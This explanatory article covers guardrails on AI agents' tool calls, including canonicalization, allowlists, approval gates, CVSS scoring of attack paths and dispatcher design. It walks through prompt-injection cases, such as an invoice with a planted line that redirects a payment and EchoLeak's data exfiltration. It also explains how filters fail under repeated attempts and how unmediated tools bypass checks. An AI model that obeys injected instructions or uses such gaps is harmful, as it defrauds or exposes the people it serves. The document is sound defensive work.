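# Guardrails on AI agents' tool calls: canonicalization, allowlists and approval gates

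## How a planted instruction becomes a tool call

An AI agent is software that connects a language model to other programs, so that text the model writes can have effects outside the conversation. The model requests those effects through *tool calls*, structured messages that name a tool and give its arguments, such as the recipient and subject line of an email. Ordinary software then executes the request. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes retrieval tools, which only collect information (a search, a file read), from execution tools, which change something (sending an email, writing a file, running a command).

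A *guardrail* on tool calls is a check between the model's request and its execution. It can allow a call, alter it, hold it for human review, or refuse it. Guardrails also catch the model's own mistakes, but most research on agent security concerns *prompt injection*, which is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions.

### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, break it into six steps:

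1. The agent receives its prompts: a system prompt from the developer and a request from the user.
2. In some agents, the software fetches background documents from a database.
3. In some agents, the model writes out a plan or a line of reasoning.
4. The model generates a tool call, consisting of a tool name and parameters.
5. The software around the model executes the call.
6. The result goes back into the model's *context*, the text it works from, and the loop returns to step 2.

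The division of labour between steps 4 and 5 makes guardrails possible. A model cannot send an email or move money itself; it can only produce text that requests the action. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes this as a contract in which the model emits a structured request and code runs the operation, either in the customer's own application or, for tools such as web search, on Anthropic's servers. OpenAI's coding agent Codex follows the same pattern. According to InfoQ (2026), the agent invokes the tool, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again, repeating this until the model signals that it has finished. An agent could make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn, according to OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, and few users would read them all.

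In step 5, the software executes the call with the user's login or an account that belongs to the service, because the mail server or bank would otherwise reject it. The bank receives a properly authenticated payment order, and nothing in the order shows which text led the model to propose it.

### Why a model confuses data with instructions

When the model generates a tool call, its context may hold the developer's rules, the user's request, three emails and a web page. The model should obey only some of this text and treat the rest as material to work on. Developers mark the parts with separators, but as Wang and colleagues explain, the model processes them as one sequence, and text from an untrusted source can imitate text from a trusted one. They describe the result as a competition for attention (the weights that determine how much each part of the input affects the output), in which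 an effective attack shifts weight from the system prompt to the attacker's words.

SQL injection is a similar problem that older software has largely solved. In this attack, someone types a database command into a field meant for a surname, for example, and the database runs it. The remedy is the parameterised query, which sends the command and the values to the database separately so that it can never interpret a value as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that no such remedy is available for language models. A model only predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word), and nothing in that process separates commands from values. Developers can train a model to prioritise the real instructions, or label the data as data. David C grants that such measures make attacks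 harder, but he thinks developers will probably never eliminate the vulnerability completely.

Researchers can measure how well a model separates instructions from data. *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?* (2024) introduced a formal definition of this separation and a proxy measure that needs no access to the model's internals. *ASIDE* (2025) takes the same approach with 9,160 pairs of instructions and inputs. The test places an unrelated instruction, called a probe, in either the instruction part or the data part of the prompt. A model scores well if it carries out the probe in the instruction part and ignores it in the data part. The separation is hard to rely on because it is a matter of degree, whereas a parameterised query always separates commands from values.

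Prompt injection is *direct* when the attacker writes into the agent's input, and *indirect* when the instruction is in something the agent reads. David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs, where a candidate has hidden a line of text instructing the model to approve the application. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking, which means getting a model to violate its safety policies. The distinction matters for tool calls because an injected instruction can be for an action that doesn't look forbidden, such as paying an invoice, which is an ordinary task for an office assistant.

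Indirect injection is the more troubling form for agents because the attacker needs no access to the agent. Of the 37 attack papers that Wang and colleagues collected up to October 2025, 20 concern indirect injection, and 27 use payloads designed to escape notice. As an example from outside the laboratory, Kim and colleagues cite EchoLeak, in which a malicious document in a company email led an agent to send sensitive data to the attacker's server without any action by the user.

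Security engineers have long called this arrangement the *confused deputy*. A program with authority acts for one party, but another party induces it to use that authority on their behalf. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and concludes that designers should limit what the deputy can do.

### Foothold and execution step

An attack on an agent has two stages, and different defences apply to each. The *foothold* is whatever the attacker controls before any harm occurs. The *execution step* turns that foothold into a harmful action.

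Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, base their risk analysis of a healthcare assistant on this division. Each attack path consists of preconditions, then an execution step, then an impact such as a leak of patient records. The preconditions they list for prompt injection are stolen credentials or session keys, malware on a user's machine, intercepted traffic, or an authorised user with bad intentions. For indirect prompt injection, the attacker must get a hidden instruction into outside content that the system will process, such as a knowledge base entry. An attempt to exploit the language model can succeed only after one of these preconditions is met.

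With this division, a defender can see what a given control can achieve. Stronger authentication makes the foothold harder to get, while narrower access to data limits the damage afterwards. Nagaraja and Bahsi apply canonicalization (converting inputs to one standard form), task allowlists (lists of what a task may do, with everything else refused) and human approval to the execution step. They model these controls as raising attack complexity or required user interaction, two metrics from a standard scale for software vulnerabilities.

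For an agent that reads mail, most of the protection has to come at the execution step, because anyone can send an email. Planting an instruction takes an attacker a few minutes, and a company cannot make it much harder without cutting itself off from its customers and suppliers.

### The invoice

Suppose an AI office assistant has four tools, which let it read mail, look up suppliers in the company's register, send mail, and make payments from the company's bank account. A clerk types: "Pay this month's invoice from the printing firm." The invoice is in the inbox and the amount, €2,400, is correct. But an attacker has added an instruction to the invoice to pay into a different account from the one in the register.

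The attacker has no password and no connection to the assistant, only one line of text planted in an attachment. The assistant carries out the attack by making the payment call. The table shows the attack at each stage of the loop when the model obeys the planted line, which it will not always do.

| Stage | What happens with no guardrail | Where a check could act |
|---|---|---|
| Request | The clerk's sentence enters the context. | An allowlist can settle, before the assistant opens any mail, which tools and payees this task needs. |
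| Reading mail | The mail tool returns the invoice, planted line included. | A filter can search the text for suspicious instructions. |
| Supplier lookup | The register returns the printing firm's true account, or the model skips the lookup. | A rule on order can refuse any payment that does not follow a lookup. |
| Proposed payment | The model emits a payment call with the right amount and the attacker's account number. | Canonicalization puts the account number into standard form, and an allowlist compares it with the register. A rule on origin can refuse an account number that came from an email. A person or an automatic reviewer can judge the call. |
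| Execution | The payment software sends the order to the bank with the company's credentials. | The last chance to prevent the payment has passed. |
| Result | A confirmation enters the context, and the assistant tells the clerk that it has paid the invoice. | Logs may reveal the fraud later. |

Most of the opportunities to intervene come after the agent proposes the payment and before it is executed. The planted instruction could have been worded in any way, in any language, but the proposed call has a definite form, with a tool name, an amount and an account number that a program can compare with other records.

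Suppose instead that the attacker writes no instruction and only replaces the account number printed at the foot of the invoice. Kim and colleagues class this separately, as malicious data injection, and mention attacker-supplied values for financial parameters as an instance. A filter that looks for instructions will find none, but the comparison with the register works as before.

### Checks on text and checks on actions

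Recent surveys classify defences slightly differently. Wang and colleagues sort 41 defence papers by the level at which each intervenes. Text-level defences (18 papers) filter or rewrite the model's inputs and outputs; model-level defences (7) retrain the model or inspect its internal states; execution-level defences (16) constrain the agent's actions. Kim and colleagues divide run-time protection into input guardrails, output guardrails, information-flow control, monitoring, and human validation, and they include checks on proposed tool calls among the output guardrails. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) uses the term "pre-action gates" for defences in which the agent's software uses an analyser's verdict to block or correct an action before any side effect occurs.

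The practical distinction beneath all these labels is between checking what the model reads or writes and checking what the system is about to do. A text filter is convenient because, as *ToolFence* (2026) points out, a developer can put one in front of an existing model without changing the tools. *ToolFence* also notes that a classifier that has passed an email has not verified that the recipient or web address in a later tool call is authorised. *Kairos* (2026) reports that on AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark of agents under attack, defences that work on text alone either leave the attack rate close to that of an undefended agent or disable the agent altogether. Refusals in conversation also do not reliably carry over to tool use, according to the studies that *CARE* (2026) reviews.

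Most companies that build on a hosted model cannot retrain it. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a defender in this position, who can insert any logic between a proposed call and its execution but cannot control the model's weights or the content that tools return. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang recommend splitting responsibilities accordingly, so that the model may propose a database query and a separate policy engine determines whether it runs.

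The point at which a guardrail intercepts an agent's actions limits what its rules can catch. One tool call may start a program that takes many actions on its own, and a guardrail that inspects only the call will miss them. *AgentBouncer* (Joos, 2026) addresses this problem for software engineering agents by checking the requests that running programs make to the operating system.

### Attack success rate and benign task success

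Tests of guardrails report two quantities. The *attack success rate* is the share of test attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. In the invoice example, an attack succeeds if the money goes to the attacker's account, whatever the assistant wrote. *Benign task success* is the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Neither number means much alone, because an assistant that refuses every payment has an attack success rate of zero for payment fraud but also fails every ordinary payment task, so the clerk has to pay the printing firm by hand.

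*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) reports that AgentDojo contains 97 tasks and 629 security test cases. CaMeL, a strict defence, derives the permitted flow of a task from the user's request and enforces policies at each tool call. The paper reports that CaMeL solves 77% of the tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended system, or about one-twelfth fewer.

Some authors count refusals per call instead of per task, and the two are easy to confuse. Joos reports that AgentBouncer cuts the attack success rate from 99.41% to 10.59%, with 0.25% failed benign tool calls. A task may involve dozens of calls, and if failures were independent, a task of forty calls would have about a 10% chance of at least one. An agent can often recover from a refused call, and Joos finds that the task success rate did not drop much.

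The attack success rate depends heavily on who designed the attacks. Wang and colleagues observe that 14 of the 37 attack papers they reviewed use automated search to find effective wording, while evaluations of defences still rely mainly on hand-written templates. A defence that keeps the rate low against templates may do worse against an attacker who adapts. The remaining 10.59% also matters more when the attacker can send a new invoice every week, though a rate measured over a fixed set of attacks does not translate directly into a persistent attacker's odds of success.

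Benign task success is also a biased measure. Wang and colleagues argue that most benchmark tasks are fully specified in the user's prompt, so a defence can ignore everything the agent reads and still score well. Real tasks are seldom fully specified. The clerk never stated the amount of the invoice, so the assistant has to take it from the same document that carries the planted line. To test such cases, they built AgentPI, a benchmark with five types of task that depend on what the agent finds as it works. They ran eight defences and found none that combined high trustworthiness, high utility and low delay. Some of the execution-level defences took up to three times the computation of an unprotected agent, and others refused so early that the agent was useless for complex tasks.

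## How guardrails change the scores for attack complexity and user interaction

A team must decide which guardrails to build while it is still designing its agent, before it has the working agent and set of attacks needed to measure an attack success rate. It can compare them at this stage using the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard scale from 0 to 10 for the severity of software vulnerabilities, maintained by the US non-profit FIRST. Two CVSS metrics are directly relevant to guardrails. *Attack complexity* (AC) describes the obstacles an attacker must overcome, and *user interaction* (UI) records whether anyone other than the attacker must take part.

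Nagaraja and Bahsi use these metrics to estimate how much canonicalization, task allowlists and human approval would reduce the risk to a healthcare assistant. They use CVSS version 3.1 because most of the vulnerability records they rely on are scored with it. The newer version 4.0 defines both metrics differently, in ways that matter for guardrails.

### The two metrics in versions 3.1 and 4.0

In CVSS 3.1, attack complexity covers the conditions beyond the attacker's control that an exploit depends on. It is Low if the attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly, and High if the attacker cannot succeed at will and must put measurable effort into preparing or carrying out the attack on that target. User interaction is None if the attacker can succeed alone, and Required if a user must do something first, such as install an application.

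FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) narrows attack complexity to the measurable actions an attacker must take to get around security protections built into the system. A new metric, *attack requirements*, covers obstacles that nobody put there for security, such as a race condition, where an attack works only if events happen to occur in the right order.

Version 4.0 also divides required user interaction into Passive and Active. In Passive interaction, the user unwittingly triggers the attack by doing something ordinary, such as visiting a website that the attacker has altered. Active interaction requires the user to take a specific, conscious step. FIRST's examples include accepting a prompt or dismissing a security warning. If a clerk has to approve a fraudulent payment before it goes out, the interaction is Active.

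In the new definition of attack complexity, FIRST specifies that an attacker who does nothing to overcome the protection will always fail. An allowlist that refuses every account missing from the supplier register meets this condition, but a classifier that misses some attacks at random does not, because an attacker can resend the same message and sometimes get through. The attack requirements metric allows for attacks that take several tries, but only where the obstacle is not a security measure. Version 4.0 therefore has no obvious way to score a guardrail that works most of the time.

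The boundary between attack complexity and user interaction has moved before. CERT/CC's *Attack Complexity*, a page from the vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, gives the wording of successive versions of the complexity metric. The earliest version rated an attack as high complexity if the victim had to do something, such as open an email. The next version had three levels, which version 3 reduced to two.

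### The exploitability formula

Version 3.1 combines four metrics into an *exploitability score*, which measures how easy an attack is:

**E = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI**

The *attack vector* (AV) describes how close the attacker has to get to the system, and *privileges required* (PR) describes the kind of account the attacker needs beforehand. FIRST assigns each value a fixed weight:

| Metric | Values and weights |
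|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.20 |
| Attack complexity (AC) | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 |
| User interaction (UI) | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |

The weights for privileges apply when the harm stays within the same security authority as the flaw, which Nagaraja and Bahsi assume throughout.

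An attack gets the highest score if anyone on the internet can carry it out with low complexity, no account and no help from a user: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.89. Raising attack complexity to High multiplies this by 0.44/0.77, a cut of 43%. Requiring user interaction multiplies it by 0.62/0.85, a cut of 27%. Required interaction has the same weight as Low privileges, so needing a clerk's approval lowers the score as much as needing an ordinary user account.

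The *base score*, the number that usually appears in vulnerability bulletins, combines exploitability with the severity of the harm. Confidentiality (C), integrity (I) and availability (A) each get a weight of 0, 0.22 or 0.56, depending on how badly the attack damages them. The impact is 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]. If the harm stays within one security authority, the base score is the sum of impact and exploitability, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. An attack that seriously damages only integrity has an impact of 3.60. With the highest exploitability, its base score is 7.5. FIRST labels scores from 7.0 to 8.9 High and scores from 4.0 to 6.9 Medium.

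The weights come from expert judgement about severity. A FIRST working group sorted real vulnerabilities into severity levels and then worked with Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until its scores matched those levels. The group accepted scores up to 0.5 outside the intended level. Nobody fitted the weights to how often attacks succeed, so a fall from 3.89 to 2.22 does not mean that 43% fewer attacks will work.

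### Attack paths in a healthcare assistant

The assistant that Nagaraja and Bahsi analyse answers questions from patients and clinicians. A web application handles user sessions, and a healthcare platform supplies patient records. Both connect to the language model through an *orchestrator*, software that plans tasks, calls tools and passes results along. Some of the tools are outside services, such as translators and clinical knowledge bases.

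Nagaraja and Bahsi consider three attacker goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patient records, and blocking access to those records. For each goal they draw an *attack-defence tree*, with the goal at the root, the different ways to reach it as branches, and defences attached to the steps they would obstruct.

To score a step, they look for a comparable flaw in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities, where each entry has a CVE number, and reuse the four exploitability metrics from its record. If several entries fit, they take the most exploitable one. If none does, they adapt the metrics of a similar flaw and document their reasons. They then combine the steps by these rules:

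- If any one of several steps is enough, the combined score is the maximum, since an attacker will choose the easiest.
- If the attacker needs all of them, the combined score is the minimum, since the hardest step decides.
- If the steps must happen in order, the minimum applies again. A path that consists of a foothold followed by an execution step therefore scores min(E of the foothold, E of the execution step).

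Nagaraja and Bahsi also adjust attack complexity. They reason that some footholds give the attacker a stable position, while others depend on rare timing or an unusual system state, so they replace the complexity of the execution step with the majority value among the available footholds. The step gets Low if most footholds have Low complexity, and High if most have High complexity or there is a tie. The other three metrics stay the same, because counting them at both stages would count the same obstacle twice.

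The tree has five alternative footholds for prompt injection aimed at medical procedures. The table shows their exploitability scores before and after Nagaraja and Bahsi apply controls to harden all five.

| Foothold | Before | Control | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hijacked user account | 2.84 | Multi-factor login and short-lived session tokens | 0.71 |
| Compromised user machine | 3.89 | Sessions tied to a verified device | 1.62 |
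| Malicious authorised user | 2.84 | Access rights limited by role | 1.23 |
| Stolen session or API key | 2.07 | Narrower permissions for each key | 0.90 |
| Intercepted web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |

Before any controls are applied, the easiest of the five footholds is the compromised machine, with an exploitability score of 3.89. Four of the five have Low attack complexity. The execution step can be direct injection, which Nagaraja and Bahsi map to CVE-2024-5184, or indirect injection, which they map to CVE-2025-46059. They give both the same metrics: network access, Low attack complexity, no privileges and no user interaction. Each scores 3.89, the same as the easiest foothold, so the whole path also scores 3.89 and has a base score of 7.5.

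The majority rule overwrites the published complexity rating of those two records but keeps their ratings for attack vector, privileges and user interaction. The general step "indirect prompt injection" therefore takes three of its four metrics from a flaw in one product. A record listing user interaction as Required would have lowered the step's score to 2.84.

### Prompt injection with and without guardrails

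This method represents a defence as a change to one or more metrics. Canonicalization raises attack complexity from Low to High, because an attack that depends on an exact string of characters may stop working once software has converted the text to a standard form. An approval gate for high-impact actions raises user interaction from None to Required. Monitoring, logs and alerts do not change the score, because they help a hospital notice an attack and limit the damage but do not increase the effort a single successful attack takes.

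Each control also has a level from 1 to 4 for the effort and disruption it involves. Level 1 is a configuration change that one engineer can make and users never see. At level 2 some users may have a minor extra step, and at level 3 several teams have to work together and users notice the friction. Level 4 changes how people across the organisation work and will probably slow the system down. Nagaraja and Bahsi put canonicalization at level 2. An approval gate in the critical path is level 4, because someone has to staff it for as long as the system runs.

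They compare four combinations of controls with the unprotected system:

| Controls | Easiest foothold | Execution step | Whole path | Base score | Cost level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 (High) | – |
| Harden one foothold, the user's machine | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 (Medium) | 3 |
| Harden all footholds | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 (Medium) | 2–3 |
| Guardrails on the execution step, without approval | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 (Medium) | 1–3 |
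| Harden all footholds and add an approval gate | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 (Medium) | 2–4 |

Hardening only the user's machine achieves little, because an attacker can switch to a hijacked account or recruit an insider. Guardrails on the execution step are more effective, even though they don't block any of these ways in. These guardrails are canonicalization, separate input channels for instructions and data, and rules against text that tries to override earlier instructions.

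The approval gate is the most expensive control in the comparison, but it does not improve the final score. Nagaraja and Bahsi add it only after hardening every foothold, which already limits the path's score to 1.62. They see this result as a strength of the method, because it lets teams see when a control would only duplicate a reduction they already have. They still recommend the gate as a last resort for high-impact clinical actions.

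### Approval when the footholds stay open

The result looks different for a system whose footholds nobody can harden. Nagaraja and Bahsi do not report scores for an approval gate on its own, or for a gate combined with canonicalization while the footholds remain open. FIRST's formula supplies them, with every other metric at its baseline value and the same impact of 3.60:

| Guardrail on the execution step | AC | UI | Exploitability | Base score | Cost level |
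|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Low | None | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Approval gate alone | Low | Required | 2.84 | 6.5 | 4 |
| Canonicalization alone | High | None | 2.22 | 5.9 | 2 |
| Both | High | Required | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2 and 4 |

Adding the approval gate to canonicalization lowers the path's score from 2.22 to 1.62, the same score as hardening all five footholds. Canonicalization requires far fewer resources than the gate, yet on its own it lowers the score more, only because the weights for attack complexity are further apart than the weights for user interaction. Neither figure depends on how carefully the approver reads or how many attacks survive canonicalization.

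The office assistant with the altered invoice is a system of this kind. The attacker's foothold is an email, which requires no account or interception, so it scores 3.89 however well the company secures its logins and devices. The path's score therefore equals the execution step's score. Nagaraja and Bahsi's calculation doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that indirect injection starts from the same five footholds as direct injection. An attacker who emails an invoice uses none of them, so the 1.62 that the hospital gets from hardening all five would not apply.

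The user interaction metric is also hard to apply to the invoice attack, which begins only when the clerk asks the assistant to pay the printing firm. In version 3.1, interaction is Required whenever a user must act before the exploit can work, so on a strict reading the attack already has that value. Its exploitability would start at 2.84, and an approval gate could not reduce it further. Version 4.0 distinguishes the clerk's request, which is Passive interaction, from approving the payment, which is Active. If the assistant works through the inbox overnight without being asked, the starting value is None in both versions.

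Replacing the human approver with software can raise the score, however accurate the software is. User interaction concerns a human other than the attacker, so an automatic reviewer could count only towards attack complexity. If canonicalization has already made complexity High, the reviewer can't raise it further, and losing the human approver would raise the path's score from 1.62 back to 2.22.

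### Orchestration errors and the task allowlist

Nagaraja and Bahsi apply the same analysis to attacks on the orchestrator. An attacker might insert an unauthorised task into the workflow, run tasks in the wrong order, plant false data in the shared memory, or impersonate an outside tool. These attacks exploit missing integrity checks, weak authentication, and shared context that the software reuses without validating it. The path's starting score is again 3.89.

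Controls on the execution step alone bring this path down to 1.62 and its base score to 5.3, at cost levels 2 to 4. Hardening all the footholds gives the same result at cost levels 3 to 4, and doing both gives no further reduction. The execution controls are a task allowlist, enforcement of the task sequence, integrity checks on data passed between stages, and required signatures on plans and on the answers that other agents return.

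Nagaraja and Bahsi give a single score of 1.62 for a bundle that includes both allowlists and signatures, so the higher score of 2.22 for canonicalization doesn't show that allowlists are worth more. They explain the reduction partly by the attacker's new need for a verified identity, and High attack complexity together with Low privileges does produce 1.62. An allowlist that raised only attack complexity would score 2.22, the same as canonicalization. The signatures probably account for the rest of the reduction, since they tie a task to an identity.

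Nagaraja and Bahsi give allowlists no separate credit in the prompt-injection case. They describe policy allowlists and filters as keeping attack complexity at High, where canonicalization has already put it. They rate the cost of these filters at levels 2 to 3, but their general cost scale places an allowlist for tool calls at levels 1 to 2.

### What the scores leave out

Every metric change in these comparisons is Nagaraja and Bahsi's judgement. For example, they argue that canonicalization disrupts brittle attacks but do not test any attacks against it. Another analyst could reasonably leave attack complexity at Low. FIRST tells analysts to assume that the attacker knows the target's general configuration and default defences, and to rate complexity as Low if the exploit then works repeatedly. An attacker who finds one phrasing that survives normalisation may be able to use it every time.

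Attack complexity also has only two values, Low and High, which hides large differences between guardrails. In the test by Joos, AgentBouncer cut the attack success rate by almost nine-tenths. Such a guardrail can at most change the CVSS complexity value from Low to High, and so can a guardrail that stops a third of attacks or an allowlist that makes a particular fraud impossible. Once complexity is High, a second guardrail does not change the value, although a team might want one because the first sometimes fails.

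The majority rule can lower a step's score even when the attacker's easiest route is unchanged. In one of Nagaraja and Bahsi's examples, an attacker has two footholds with Low complexity, and the defender hardens one of them. The rule resolves the resulting tie as High, which lowers the execution step's score in FIRST's formula from 2.84 to 1.62. But the attacker can still use the other foothold, from which the execution step is no harder than before. Nagaraja and Bahsi call this tie-break conservative, but in a risk assessment that word normally means erring towards more risk, and High complexity produces the lower score. The rule does not affect the final prompt-injection results, because the hardened footholds limit the path to 1.62 anyway.

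Repeated attempts are probably the most serious omission for guardrails that work by probability. FIRST states that attack complexity in version 4.0 has nothing to do with the time or the number of attempts an attacker needs. Suppose a check misses 5% of attacks and each attempt is independent. The chance that at least one of *n* attempts gets through is 1 − 0.95ⁿ:

| Attempts | Chance that at least one succeeds |
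|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 23% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |

An attacker who sends one doctored invoice a week would be more likely than not to succeed within 14 weeks, while one who can send hundreds of messages a day would need only minutes. If a second check also missed 5% of attacks, and its failures were unrelated to those of the first, only 0.25% would pass both, and an attacker would need 277 attempts to reach an even chance. Adding the second check would not change the CVSS score, because attack complexity was already rated High.

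Real attempts are seldom independent. A program that applies a fixed rule either blocks a given attack every time or misses it every time. Two text filters trained on similar examples may also miss the same attacks. Some attackers get only one try, because a failed attempt alerts the target. A team therefore needs to know how a guardrail fails as well as how often, but the exploitability formula includes neither.

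### Base score or environmental score

Nagaraja and Bahsi report their results as base scores, but FIRST intends the base score to describe the vulnerability itself, wherever the software runs. Defences that one organisation has added belong in the *environmental metrics*, which let users of the software override the published values for their own installations. FIRST gives custom firewall filters and access lists as examples of such defences, and a hospital's own list of permitted tasks is similar.

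The hospital would arrive at 5.9 or 5.3 either way, because the environmental versions of the metrics, called modified attack complexity and modified user interaction, have the same weights. But the choice affects whom the score applies to. If a vendor published a base score of 5.9 based on one customer's allowlist, every customer without an allowlist would underestimate its own risk, which is still 7.5. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* describes base scores as worst-case severity independent of any particular system. Under version 4.0, people are also supposed to label their scores, using CVSS-B for base metrics alone and CVSS-BE for a score that includes environmental ones.

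Nagaraja and Bahsi's approach is partly defensible because they are assessing a system at the design stage. If the designers build canonicalization into the product for every customer, it is a default defence, which a base score may reflect. The same could be true of an approval prompt that is switched on by default in a coding agent.

However, many agents let the user switch such prompts off. In its user guide to version 3.1, FIRST tells analysts to assume any reasonable configuration that the attack needs. Its examples of unreasonable configurations include disabling security features and using a setting that the vendor has told customers never to use. An agent's "run without asking" mode only partly fits that description, because it disables a security feature but the vendor may offer it as a normal way of working. An analyst who considers the mode reasonable would score the agent as if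 it had no gate.

### Whether CVSS can tell these attacks apart

Some researchers doubt that CVSS suits attacks on language models. Mansour Bahar and Wazan (2024), in *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks*, used CVSS and three other systems to score 56 attacks, eight from each of seven types, including prompt injection, jailbreaks and model extraction. The scores varied very little between attacks, and systems with more general factors separated the attacks better than those with fixed sets of values, such as CVSS. Mansour Bahar and Wazan say this is because security engineers designed the metrics for technical flaws in software and networks, whereas many of these attacks manipulate a model's decisions without exploiting any such flaw.

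The scoring method may have contributed to the uniformity. Three language models rated every attack, and the researchers averaged and rounded the ratings for each factor, which tends to remove differences. They then reviewed the models' reasoning. To check the method, they had the models score nine known vulnerabilities, and the CVSS metrics exactly matched the official ones for seven. But those vulnerabilities date from 2014 to 2019, and their official scores had been public for years. The models may have reproduced some of those scores from their training data, which they could not do for attacks that nobody had scored.

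Nagaraja and Bahsi reply that the problem lies in scoring each attack in isolation, and that CVSS does distinguish between attacks once an analyst combines the steps into complete paths. Their results only partly support this, because 13 of the 15 attack branches in their summary tables have a base score of 7.5. The other two are an intercepted web session, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, at 6.5.

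Nagaraja and Bahsi acknowledge the clustering and trace it to two of their choices. They selected attacks that an outsider can launch over a network with little difficulty, and they gave every goal the same High impact in a single dimension. They consider the absolute score less important than how it changes when a team adds defences. After treatment the scores spread out to 6.5, 5.9 and 5.3, but this spread comes from metric changes that they chose themselves.

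The trees are more reliable than the scores. Prompt injection and orchestration errors both score 7.5, so the scores alone give a hospital no reason to treat them differently. The trees show that prompt injection depends mostly on compromised user devices and weak checks on prompts, while orchestration errors depend on missing integrity checks and poor separation of data inside the orchestrator. A hospital can use this to decide where to put a guardrail, even if it has to run its own attacks to find out how well the guardrail works.

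## Intercepting every call before it runs

Canonicalization, allowlists and approval gates all depend on one checkpoint between the model's proposed call and the tool. A call that reaches the tool some other way bypasses all three.

### The decision function

Jin, Jiao and Tong (2026), in *Agentao*, describe a runtime (the software that runs an agent's loop and its tools) whose checkpoint computes one function:

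**D(tool, arguments, state, policy) → allow, ask or deny**

The model supplies the tool name and the arguments. The state is what the runtime has recorded about the session, such as earlier calls and the permission level the user chose. The policy is the set of rules written by whoever deploys the agent. "Ask" means the call waits for a person or an automatic reviewer.

For the doctored invoice, the tool is the payment tool, and the arguments are €2,400 and the attacker's account number. If the policy permits payments only to accounts in the supplier register, the function returns "deny".

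A *dispatcher* is the code that computes this function and acts on the result. A simple one looks like this:

```
dispatch(proposal, state, policy):
    try:
        call = fixed_copy(canonicalize(proposal))

        if not policy.permits(call, state.task):
            return refuse("not permitted for this task")

        verdict = policy.check_history(call, state)
        if verdict == ASK:
            verdict = review(call, state)    # person or model
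        if verdict != ALLOW:
            return refuse("breaks a rule or lacks approval")

        state.record(call)       # uses up any quota or approval
    on any error:
        return refuse("a check failed")

    return execute(call)
```

Canonicalization comes first because every later step compares the arguments with stored values. An account number typed with spaces would not match the same number stored in the register without spaces. The allowlist and the history rules could run in either order, since a call must pass both, but checking the allowlist usually takes less work because it needs only the call and the task.

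Review comes last partly because it is slow. In Joos's tests, AgentBouncer made an average of 28,167 decisions per coding task, mostly about small operations such as opening a file. Fixed rules and stored decisions settled all but 7.8 of them on average. Sending every decision to a language model would have taken about 25.5 hours and cost $13 per task, instead of 25 seconds and less than half a cent.

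The order also limits what a reviewer can get wrong. In *Kairos*, the reviewer decides only on actions that the policy leaves open, so an attacker who persuades the reviewer still cannot get a forbidden action approved.

A refusal should reach the model as well as the log. In Amazon's Strands toolkit, the model receives the reason for a cancelled call as the tool's result, according to AWS re:Post's *Using Strands hooks to deterministically control your agent*. The office assistant could then tell the clerk that the account number does not match the register.

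### Agentao's layered permissions

Agentao splits the policy into layers and goes through them in a fixed order until one gives an answer:

1. Deny anything on a built-in list of unsafe actions.
2. In read-only mode, deny any tool not marked as read-only.
3. Deny anything that matches a restriction set for this run.
4. Apply the rules of the host, the application that contains the agent. These can allow, ask or deny.
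5. Apply the rules of the current permission mode.
6. If nothing has matched, ask if the tool's description requires confirmation. Otherwise, allow the call.

The first three layers can only block calls, so a broad permission in the host's rules cannot override a restriction set for one task. The modes are preset levels of authority. For example, "workspace-write" allows controlled edits to project files, requires approval for broad shell or network actions, and blocks destructive commands.

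The procedure, which Jin and colleagues describe as conservative, refuses malformed calls and unknown tools. Its weak point is the last layer, where a registered tool that no rule mentions runs without confirmation unless its developer required it. An operator who wants a true allowlist has to end the host's rules with one that denies everything else.

Agentao shows how to organise such a checkpoint, but Jin and colleagues claim no formal guarantee and report no measurements, so it gives no evidence of how many attacks one would stop.

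### The tool-call hook in Strands

Strands, a kit for building agents, leaves the policy to the developer, who can enforce it with *hooks*. These are functions that the kit runs automatically at certain moments, such as just before a tool call. In AWS's *Extend Amazon Bedrock Guardrails to Tool Interactions Using the Strands Agents SDK*, the hook sends the call's arguments to Bedrock Guardrails, a service that screens content for things such as personal data. If the service flags them, the hook sets `cancel_tool` and the tool does not run. AWS recommends combining quick fixed checks, such as allowlists, with slower ones that use AI.

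A checkpoint can easily leave gaps. The sample code checks only arguments stored as text, so it would not examine a list of recipients or a payment amount stored as a number. If a developer limits the hook to named tools, it also skips every other tool, including any added later.

Strands also has a more structured version of the hook. According to Strands Agents, its handlers return one of five decisions: proceed, confirm, deny, guide or transform. The first three correspond to allow, ask and deny.

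### Every route to an effect

Security engineers call a check *complete mediation* when every route to the protected action passes through it. Suppose the office assistant also has a tool for running commands and can read a file containing the bank's login details. A command could then send a payment order straight to the bank, and the dispatcher would never receive a payment call.

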